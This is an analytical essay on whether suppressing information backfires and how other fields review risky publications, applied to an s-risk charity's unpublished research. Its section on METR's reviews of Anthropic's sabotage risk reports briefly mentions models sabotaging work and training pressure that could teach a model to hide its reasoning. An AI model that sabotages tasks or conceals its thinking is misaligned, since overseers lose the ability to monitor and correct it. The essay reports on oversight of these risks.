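The psychologist Stephen Worchel and a colleague tested part of the claim in an experiment published in 1973. They told people that they were going to hear a speech in favour of a certain position, then told some of them that a group had censored it, either one they had rated positively or one they had rated negatively.

In experiments published in 1973 and 1975, Worchel and his colleagues tried to separate two explanations for an earlier finding that censorship moves people towards the censored view. Balance theory holds that people like to disagree with those they dislike, so the shift should appear only when they dislike the censor. Reactance theory holds that people value a freedom more when someone takes it away, so the shift should appear whoever the censor is. Censorship tended to make people keener to hear the speech and more favourable to its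 position. This broadly fits reactance theory, though dislike of the censor may add to the effect.

The participants had expected to hear the speech and knew its topic and which side it took. Someone who has never heard of a CLR working paper has not been denied anything they expected to read. The experiments also measured opinions and wishes, and someone who says they would like to hear a speech may make no effort to find it. The experiments are good evidence that visible censorship can make an idea more attractive, but they don't show that the idea reaches more people.

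The most detailed evidence of how people behave comes from China. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. In a 2018 study, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts analysed 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone posting from there after the block must have used a virtual private network (VPN) or similar software to get round the national firewall.

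After the block, the average number of people in Hobbs and Roberts's sample who posted on a given day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 47 per cent stopped. Hobbs and Roberts state that the block did not produce a Streisand effect, because overall use of the censored site went down. But 53 per cent carried on, which they thought might correspond to between 8 and 16 million people. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China in a single day.

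Once they had this software, people could also reach sites that the government had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked, on subjects such as human rights and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, received about 160,000 more views than in the week before. Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect, in which people look for a way round the censor to keep up a habit and then find other forbidden material they had not been looking for.

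Hobbs and Roberts had good reasons to doubt that the protests caused the surge. Twitter use on the mainland jumped on the day of the block, not during the first two days of protest, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong. Almost 80 per cent of the accounts that the new users first followed had to do with entertainment, the arts or sport. Because people who tag their location are not typical users, Hobbs and Roberts also used app rankings and Wikipedia views, though they could not tell which of the Wikipedia views came from China.

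This gateway effect hardly applies to unpublished research, because nobody habitually reads it. It would be more relevant if CLR suddenly took down a popular essay, since regular readers might come across more extreme writing while searching for copies. The same study gives some support to quiet restriction. Hong Kong, which the firewall does not cover, had roughly 65 times as many Twitter users per internet user as the mainland. Most people on the mainland had apparently grown used to the existing block and did not bother to get round it.

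In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that during the pandemic people followed the news more closely, got round the firewall more often and came across politically sensitive information unrelated to the virus. The study shows why the Streisand effect is difficult to test, though it does not test the effect itself. Censors often act during a crisis, and the crisis itself makes people more curious, so a surge of interest after an act of censorship may be due to the crisis instead.

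Two other recent findings come closer to a direct test. A 2025 study of American book bans found that circulation of the banned titles rose by an average of 12 per cent compared with similar unbanned titles. In October 2020 Twitter briefly blocked a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that shares rose from 5,500 every fifteen minutes to about 10,000. The increase was much larger, but the story was new and already spreading fast, and there was no similar unblocked story to compare it with. The book study is therefore more convincing, and its effect is modest. Readers could also still buy a banned book or borrow it from another library, which is not true of an internal memo.

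These studies support a limited version of the claim. Interest in banned material often rises when people see the ban and can still get the material, and the increase is sometimes small and occasionally enormous. None of the studies compares quietly withholding work with publishing it normally, which is the choice CLR usually faces.

### The secrets that held

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often suppression backfires, because successful attempts leave little to write about. Wikipedia's list of examples includes only incidents that the media or other sources have described as Streisand effects, so it would leave out a photograph that a website quietly removed at someone's request.

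A LessWrong commenter made this point about the basilisk itself, arguing that censorship might work 99 per cent of the time and that the basilisk might be one of the rare failures. The commenter gave the example of a large Reddit forum about technology, where a program deleted every post about the car company Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another user reported a person who had posted on Reddit for three years without realising that moderators had hidden everything they wrote. Both are anecdotes, and both are also failures of secrecy because somebody eventually noticed, but they suggest how long a silent removal can last.

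Censorship that works 99 per cent of the time can still be a mistake if its failures attract enough readers. If moderators delete 1,000 obscure posts that would each have had 500 readers, and 990 vanish but the other ten attract 100,000 readers each, the deletions have raised total readings from half a million to a million. Counting only the famous cases exaggerates how often suppression fails, but the failure rate doesn't measure how much attention a single failure can bring.

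A better test would list every decision to remove or withhold something before anyone knew the outcome, then count the readers in each case. The book study comes close because it starts with banned titles rather than titles that became famous. This is much harder to do for private research because only the organisation knows what it has withheld.

A secret can also get out without secrecy having drawn attention to it. One computer security researcher discovered a way to attack the system that translates website names into network addresses. He did not publish his paper on it, and shared it only with trusted colleagues and an official team that responds to security incidents. The attack became known anyway. Years later he still did not know whether someone had passed the paper on carelessly, a hacker had stolen it or other attackers had found the method independently. Nothing suggests that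 withholding the paper drew attention to the attack.

### Announcing that there is something to hide

CLR told donors about its unpublished research in a footnote. That footnote could itself be an attention hazard, because anyone who reads it learns that a group of specialists has thought about terrible futures and found something it would rather not publish.

Someone looking for an effective threat could learn from the footnote that research on the subject may exist, but it does not name a method or indicate that any method works. It adds very little to the general account of such threats that CLR has already published. Announcing that researchers had discovered a way to make such threats with unusually few resources would be far worse, even without any details, because others would learn that a search was likely to succeed.

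A thief would learn from CLR's secrecy that it has private files that might be worth stealing. The hint of forbidden knowledge could make the field more attractive to curious newcomers. This may help CLR recruit, but it could also attract people who care more about being among the few who know than about reducing suffering.

So far the announcement seems to have attracted little notice, and nothing comparable to the basilisk story has grown up around CLR. It probably helped that the statement is in a footnote to a long fundraising review, where donors are likely to find it and few other people will look. The announcement also has no villain or victim, and there is no deleted post to recover.

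Defenders of selective disclosure can therefore reply that quiet non-publication rarely sets off the effect. People react strongly when they lose something they had or expected to have, and they can act on their curiosity when copies are still in circulation. Neither condition holds for a draft that only a few colleagues have read. In the earlier formula, q is small, and N may be small too because outsiders who notice have nothing to pass on. The reply fits both the experiments and the Chinese data, but its main support is the absence of visible failures, which the selection problem makes hard to interpret.

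Secrecy usually gains little when few people would read the work. CLR's 2022 series on AI conflict was public and drew little discussion, so publishing much of its technical work would hardly make s-risks more salient, and keeping that work private protects the public very little. The case for withholding is stronger when a text would be widely read, or when it would help the few people who might misuse it, even if hardly anyone else read it.

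Sharing documents privately also becomes riskier as more people take part, because any fellow, workshop guest or outside reviewer might leak one or fall out with the organisation. Readers who then learn that a document was private may take that as a sign that it is important. The Effective Altruism Foundation's non-public guidelines drew this kind of attention in 2019, after Knutsson wrote about them.

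Hiding the fact that it withholds work would probably make matters worse for CLR. Donors would be giving money without knowing how little of the work they could check, and if they found out later, an ordinary editorial choice would look like a cover-up. CLR would be safer mentioning unpublished work briefly and giving mundane reasons where they are true, since hardly anyone becomes curious on hearing that a paper is unfinished.

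If a private text leaks, the basilisk affair suggests replying to it rather than trying to suppress it. For about five years, LessWrong's members could not explain on their own site that they thought Roko was wrong, and other people's version of their beliefs became the accepted one. CLR would be in a similar position if it stayed silent after a leak. A short public statement of what the document was for and which of its conclusions CLR still accepts would give journalists and worried readers something more reliable than guesswork.

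## How have other fields reviewed risky publications, and would their methods work here?

Unlike the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), some other fields have publicly settled who decides what to withhold, what test they apply, and what happens when people disagree. In biology, a government board advises, and in computer security, a deadline forces publication. Some AI safety organisations have internal rules, and one AI developer lets outsiders read the passages it cuts from its safety reports.

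### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*, about changes to the H5N1 bird flu virus that let it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets to predict spread between people. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, to review the papers. Its 25 voting members range from microbiologists to specialists in law enforcement. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding a publicly funded project's results after submission because of possible misuse.

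In December 2011, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the main finding, that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The following month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but they ended the pause only after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

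At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka clarified what their viruses could do. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries then called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or its risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. Over two days in March, the board's members questioned the authors, heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, provided that he clarified some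 scientific points and added nothing that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

The majority thought neither revised paper described such a virus. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information. The minority thought Fouchier's altered viruses did spread through the air and looked as dangerous as the strain he started with. They doubted anyone could use the data soon, because surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread, and natural strains might evolve differently.

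The reversal also had a practical cause. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction could not work because there was no good international way to send the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The board's majority and minority agreed that the government urgently needed a way to do this. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the board's caution in December was mistaken.

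The board could only advise. It sent its recommendations to the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary, who accepted them on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board also concluded that the manuscript stage is too late to start looking for hazards. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy under which officials look for possible misuse while they are funding and supervising research. The government has continued to emphasise early decisions, and in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that gives pathogens dangerous new abilities until officials replaced the 2024 oversight policy. CLR could likewise assess an experiment on spiteful language models before anyone runs it, when stopping would waste less work.

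The board's test for publication would be hard to apply to s-risk research. The threats that CLR studies lie mostly in the future, so the board would presumably publish nearly all of its work. But someone who thinks astronomical suffering is at stake could invoke the exception for overwhelming risks to block almost any text. A charity that borrowed the test would need to limit this exception, for example by requiring the author to describe a plausible route from the text to the harm.

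The board could also examine data on particular viruses, and even then a third of its members disagreed with the majority about what one paper showed. An s-risk reviewer assessing, say, an essay on extortion by future AI systems would have no such data. But CLR is better placed than the board was to share work selectively, because it already sends documents to selected researchers, and a field of a few dozen people can do this by email. Several governments could not organise such sharing for flu.

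### Deadlines in computer security

Someone who finds a flaw in software usually reports it privately to the company that makes it. The company confirms the flaw and sends users a fix, and then the finder publishes the details. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder also sets a deadline for publishing, even if the company hasn't acted, because attackers may find the same flaw and a company under no pressure may put off the fix.

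The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws between finders and companies, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days. It may choose another date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw. If the company does so in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so users can install the repair. It allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

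The person who finds a software flaw controls when to disclose it, without a committee deciding whether it is too dangerous to discuss, and both sides can check the claim by running the attack. By Project Zero's own count, companies took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days in 2018. Its disclosure deadline was probably not the only reason, but a fixed date seems compatible with prompt repairs.

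Nobody can release a fix for the belief that human extinction would be good, and no company is responsible for the general idea of threatening a compassionate opponent. A deadline only makes sense when somebody will use the time, so delaying publication of such material for 90 days would achieve nothing.

Some of CLR's newer work does meet that condition, such as Anthony DiGiovanni's tests of the commitments that language models make. If he found a serious mistake in one company's model, CLR could send the company the test and agree a publication date. The company could retrain the model, and CLR could rerun the test to see whether the mistake was gone.

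But the method would work less well than it does for software. A company that has released a model for anyone to download cannot fix the copies people already have. If several companies' models make the same mistake, CLR has to tell them all at about the same time, and one may leak the information. CLR also depends on AI companies to adopt its proposals, so publishing over a company's objections would be harder for CLR than it is for Google.

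### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI did not say who would decide or mention any outside reviewer.

MIRI's main fear was that work on safety would also help people build more powerful AI. Nate Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up, so a discovery of that kind would be safe to share widely. Probability theory helped researchers invent modern machine learning, although its founders could not have foreseen this. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it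 would make, so it favoured long delays before publication.

Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers before releasing it. Besides, MIRI thought its early ideas were too confused to help many outsiders.

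MIRI said it expected to have more trouble judging possible recruits and to get less criticism and fewer useful ideas from outside. It also expected that donors would be unable to tell whether the work deserved their money. Overall, it still predicted a significant gain in speed.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares reported that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had looked for new foundations for AI that would be easier to make safe, without relying on the usual machine learning methods. He did not know whether it failed because the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He also thought they had moved too slowly.

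This does not prove that secrecy caused the failure. Difficult research often fails, and nobody can know how fast MIRI would have progressed if it had worked publicly. But outsiders who have not seen the work cannot help choose between Soares's three explanations, and a team with a similar idea could repeat the mistake. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default and warned that its published work was unrepresentative.

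MIRI still raised money despite fears that it would lose donations. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, about $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and it decided not to hold a formal fundraiser. CLR could not count on donors being as patient, since it had a shortfall in 2022.

By its next strategy update, MIRI (2024) had prioritised policy and public communication over research. It called candid communication a good default, but it meant explaining its view of the danger from AI, which does not require releasing technical results.

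MIRI's reasoning applies to CLR's internal benchmark, but it applies poorly to essays on ethics or work on surrogate goals. MIRI could also wait for its ideas to mature before trying to persuade anyone, whereas CLR has long asked donors and other authors to act on its view of the risks.

### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* for staff in 2022. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of advanced AI, such as a faster way to train models. It expressly excludes information that might merely embarrass the company. CLR and the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) have never made this distinction in their published reasons for caution, and an s-risk group could easily adopt it.

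Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, one or more groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Each secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it and what they may tell others. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, acts as "infohazard coordinator" and has access to every project. Anyone who deliberately leaks information will be dismissed, including senior managers.

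Under Conjecture's rules, making a project secret is much easier than releasing it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. He and every member must agree before a secret project can become private. A private project can be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the rules, and said it was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others.

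Conjecture uses arithmetic to explain why it keeps the circles small. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is only 21 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. For a group of 21, the number of outside researchers at EAF's 2019 workshop, the chance would be 34 per cent if each were 95 per cent reliable. The calculation assumes that people's lapses are independent and counts every lapse equally, though a remark to one friend does far less harm than a post online. It still shows why private sharing gets riskier as the circle grows.

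Readers pointed out that a project with many members needs more people to agree before it can open up, which is the veto problem again. One commenter, who worked at the organisation behind LessWrong, warned that outside advisers take months over what should take days. The commenter also pointed out that Leahy would have nobody to discuss the whole picture with, and proposed that two people know everything and that the coordinator answer requests within set times.

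The rules also give little guidance on how to recognise a hazard. They list five examples and otherwise leave the coordinator and the project leaders to decide. One example is letting outsiders learn that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for faster training, because that interest would attract attention. Staff may admit, if asked, that they follow a secrecy policy, but the advice elsewhere is usually to avoid implying that a hazard exists.

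Conjecture tried to stop secrecy from conferring status. It told staff that knowing a secret is not a sign of rank, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one does not. It also considered making sure that nobody had only secret work, and two colleagues volunteered to listen to people who found the silence hard. Newcomers to biosecurity have complained that they defer to senior people whose reasons they cannot hear, so an s-risk group has reason to consider such rules. But Conjecture wrote the published version of its rules before it had much experience of using them, so it is good evidence of what the company intended but almost no evidence of the results.

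The access documents would suit CLR best because they would record who has read each internal paper, which matters after staff leave. Approval by outsiders is harder to copy because the obvious candidates in s-risk research are CLR's former colleagues, fellows and grant recipients.

### Outsiders who read what a company cut

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic wrote a report on the chance that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage work in ways that lead to a later catastrophe. It gave the full text and a version with cuts to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR spent about ten weeks on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and asked four things about the cuts:

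- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Does METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gives in public?
- Do the cuts strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Do any of the cuts affect METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred and gave two reasons for the cuts, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR found the cuts justified on balance, but thought some of the missing details, on how the models differed from one another and from an earlier one, were important to its own conclusions. It recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and Anthropic did.

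Access also let METR catch an error. Anthropic had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by publication.

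METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five passages cut from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR agreed that these labels were appropriate, though one of the passages was commercially sensitive but contained no actual intellectual property. It thought "public safety" was too narrow a label for the fifth, which also concerned the company's operational security. METR said that disclosing the passages would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

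METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised several of Anthropic's arguments. Most of the mistakes it found were in the published reasoning, which gives readers some assurance that the cuts did not hide the weak points.

METR's independence was limited. Anthropic checked both reviews under a non-disclosure agreement, and in 2026 it could also have blocked publication. It did not use that power, and the check led METR to reword only one minor point. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future. Anthropic did let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared.

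METR judged only the passages Anthropic had cut from the report. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out other information it had shared in private. A company could therefore pass this kind of review by never putting an awkward fact in the report.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust is a separate body with a say in who sits on the company's board. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the governance institute GovAI welcome the reports but say the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

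This model suits s-risk research better than the others because METR's questions do not depend on who might misuse the text or on anyone being able to repair a flaw. A competent outsider could tell whether CLR had described a document's contents fairly and whether a published conclusion depended on the missing part. Judging how likely the feared harm is would remain difficult. CLR would also have to publish full documents with marked gaps instead of the separate summaries it tends to publish, which don't show readers where material is missing.

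### What a small charity could do

CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) could adopt cheaper versions of these methods. The table shows the closest known practice to each of six possible measures.

| Measure | Closest known practice at an s-risk group |
|---|---|
| Written criteria | EAF's guidelines of 2019 covered wording, and CLR committed itself to them until at least the end of 2022 |
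| Reviewer from outside the circle | CLR asks outside researchers for comments on drafts, but nobody outside is known to judge what it withholds |
| Public list of withheld topics | None, though CLR's reviews and agendas mention some unpublished work |
| Dated reconsideration | None for texts, though EAF set a date for reassessing its guidelines, which CLR then postponed |
| Route of appeal | None known |
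| Funder disclosure | CLR names its main funders but does not appear to say whether any of them influences what it publishes |

CRS does not appear to have published a procedure of any of these kinds.

**Written criteria** would take the least effort. Before withholding a text, an author would write down who might misuse it and how, what would change the decision, and whether the real reason is a hazard, the group's reputation or an unfinished draft. This might take an hour per text, and the record would remain after staff left. DiGiovanni's published explanation for keeping the benchmark internal already contains most of this information. But someone must still make the judgement, as Conjecture's policy shows, and an author who wants to avoid embarrassment can usually think of a hazard. Outsiders also could not tell whether anyone followed the criteria.

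An outside reviewer could check that. METR spent ten weeks on one report, which would be too much for a small charity, but a reviewer might read three or four withheld texts a year and answer METR's questions about each. The reviewer should choose them at random from a complete list, because a group that picks the texts will tend to pick the easy ones. The reviewer's expertise should also match the text. A game theorist could assess a paper on commitments, while someone who studies political violence would know more than any s-risk researcher about whether an essay might inspire an attack.

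The main expense would be the reviewer's fee and the staff time spent explaining the background. Each reviewer is also one more person who could leak the text. A reviewer who hopes for a grant or a job from CLR isn't independent, and one with no connection to the field may accept CLR's account of the danger without being able to test it. CLR would need some power to remove hazardous details from the review, but it could agree in advance not to block the verdict. If it announced each review at the start, readers would notice if no verdict appeared.

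**A public list of withheld topics** would show donors roughly how much they cannot see. Project Zero began trying something similar in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. Each year, CLR could publish the number of finished but unpublished texts under headings such as bargaining, model behaviour and strategy, with the type of reason for each.

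The list would take about a day a year to prepare if the group already kept records. It could draw attention, though, and in such a small field even a broad heading might reveal what a particular researcher is doing. Headings that match the group's published agendas would add little to what outsiders already know. An unusual heading, such as a new method of coercion, could help a malicious reader, so the group should use a broader category instead. A list can also be incomplete, so it is much more useful if the reviewer has checked it against the files.

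**Dated reconsideration** adapts the deadline to cases where nobody is working on a repair. On the set date, the group decides again whether to publish. The bird flu board changed its recommendation within four months, after it received clearer papers and new information. Without a second meeting, the first decision would have stood. For CLR's benchmark, an event might be a better trigger than a date. Once AI companies' models can easily solve the problems, the companies would gain little by training on them, so CLR would lose little by publishing.

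Rereading old texts is a burden for an organisation that already struggles to write up its work, and CLR's delay in reassessing its guidelines shows how easily review dates slip. The organisation also has to decide what happens to texts that nobody reviews on time. It could make unfinished or merely embarrassing ones public by default, and keep hazardous ones private but report them as overdue.

**An appeal process** would let an author who wants to publish, or an outsider who has asked to read something, have a refusal reviewed by someone who had no part in it. A trustee without a research role could hear the few cases that arise. This would take little work but might also achieve little. Researchers may not want to challenge colleagues on whom their next contract depends, and outsiders can't appeal about texts they have never heard of, so the process would be of little use to them without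 the public list. A trustee would probably also defer to the researchers on technical questions, unless the outside reviewer could advise.

**Funder disclosure** means stating whether any funder has asked the group to change, delay or withhold publications, or has made a grant partly because of how the group communicates. One sentence in each annual review would be enough, and if no funder had done so, the sentence could say that. Such a statement in 2019 might have answered much of what Knutsson asked about the Open Philanthropy grant. It could not cover informal pressure, such as an author guessing what a funder would like, and a funder might object to having its conversations described.

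A grantmaker that already has private access to CLR's research could also pay for an independent reviewer and ask that the verdicts be public, so that small donors benefit too. But Open Philanthropy has had its own views on how people should communicate about future suffering, so the reviewer would need to be free to disagree with the funder as well as with CLR.
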